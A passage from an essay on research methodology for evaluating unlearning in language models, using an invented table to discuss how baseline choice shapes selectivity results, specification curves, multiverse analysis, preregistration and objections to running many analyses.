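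| Biology text | Fixed steps | Written | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Biology text | Fixed forget score | Multiple choice | 35 | 25 | 26 |
| Biology text | Fixed forget score | Written | 46 | 28 | 32 |

The highest and lowest selectivities in the table, 41 and 9, are both in the fourth row. They come from the same model and differ only in the baseline. Every value is positive, so the method is at least somewhat selective with all of these baselines.

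A specification curve plots such results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. For ordinary biology, the curve would run 9, 14, 15, 19, 19, 20, 25, 28. The marks would show that the two highest values both come from training on biology text and stopping at a fixed forget score.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies the use of language models to label data, distinguishes the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable setup gives a false conclusion from whether any setup gives it. In the invented table, for example, two of the eight setups give a selectivity of at least 25 against ordinary biology. A team that wants to report that result can use one of those two, but a team that picked a setup at random would get it only a quarter of the time.

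These shares aren't probabilities that a conclusion is true. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss the mistake of reading such shares as probabilities, known as the "illusion of probability". If the team added three more encyclopedias as training sets, most of the curve would come from setups resembling Wikipedia, but the evidence for those results would be no stronger.

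Rohrer and colleagues also warn against combining analyses that answer different questions. The table therefore has separate columns for biology and history. The model may have lost different amounts of history and ordinary biology, so a difference between the columns doesn't reflect uncertainty about a single number. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) separates two kinds of statistical model for the same reason.

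Multiverse results differ from study to study. In that paper's reanalysis of a text classification study, most results went in the same direction as the original. By contrast, in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), only six of 3,072 combinations matched the original study on all four outcomes, and about a third supported the opposite of at least one original claim.

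### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to name the baseline and justify it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to explain why a metric suits their study, and doesn't accept earlier use by others as a sufficient reason. By that standard, "MMLU is the usual test" doesn't justify using MMLU to show that a model kept its knowledge of biology. Simmons and colleagues ask authors to list every measure they collected and every condition they ran, and to begin the list with "only". An unlearning paper could say, "We tested only on MMLU and college biology." Authors who had also tested on other datasets couldn't write that sentence without lying.

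*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, suggests measuring utility with the tests that a developer already runs before releasing any model. Because the developer chose these tests before anyone started unlearning, nobody could have picked them to make the method look good, an advantage the review doesn't mention.

Using separate retain data for training, tuning and testing prevents the overfitting described above. Reporting results by distance from the target, as Rinberg and colleagues do, makes local losses harder to hide, though researchers still have to choose how to measure distance.

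Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another review, recommends declaring thresholds, budgets and observation times in advance. But because the models and datasets are already public, a researcher could run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register a plan and then apply it to the first eligible model released afterwards. An unlearning team could commit to its retain sets, settings and stopping rule in the same way. The team then couldn't pick a baseline by its result on the new model, but it could still commit to one it already knew was easy, so readers would still need to judge its justification for the choice.

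### Objections

Running all 432 combinations in the earlier menu would take a lot of computing power for a large model, but it would require only 72 training runs, because the test sets need no training and both stopping rules can use saved versions of the same run. By comparison, Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials for each of their eight methods, or up to 216 in all, on a model with about a billion weights. A team with less computing power could train one model and test it on several retain sets, which would still prevent the worst misunderstandings.

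Many of the baselines are unreasonable, which is a serious problem because a critic could make any result look fragile by adding bad analyses. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects. Rohrer and colleagues describe a multiverse analysis that seemed to show large variation until another researcher specified the exact question. Much of the variation turned out to come from the many analyses that were unjustified. Researchers can address this by leaving out unreasonable baselines and giving their reasons, preferably before seeing the results. People will still disagree, but readers can examine the choices they disagree about if those choices are stated. For example, one team's multiverse analysis found only a small association between teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology, while another team analysed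 the same data with different choices and found a substantial one for girls and social media.

Averaging hides the baseline that matters. In the invented table, the selectivity figures average 25.5 for training on Wikipedia and 22 for training on biology text, so Wikipedia seems better. For ordinary biology alone, the averages are 15.5 and 21.75, so biology text seems better. A multiverse analysis doesn't require an average, however. If the researchers publish both the biology and history columns, a hospital that needs the model to answer questions about biology can read the first and ignore the second.
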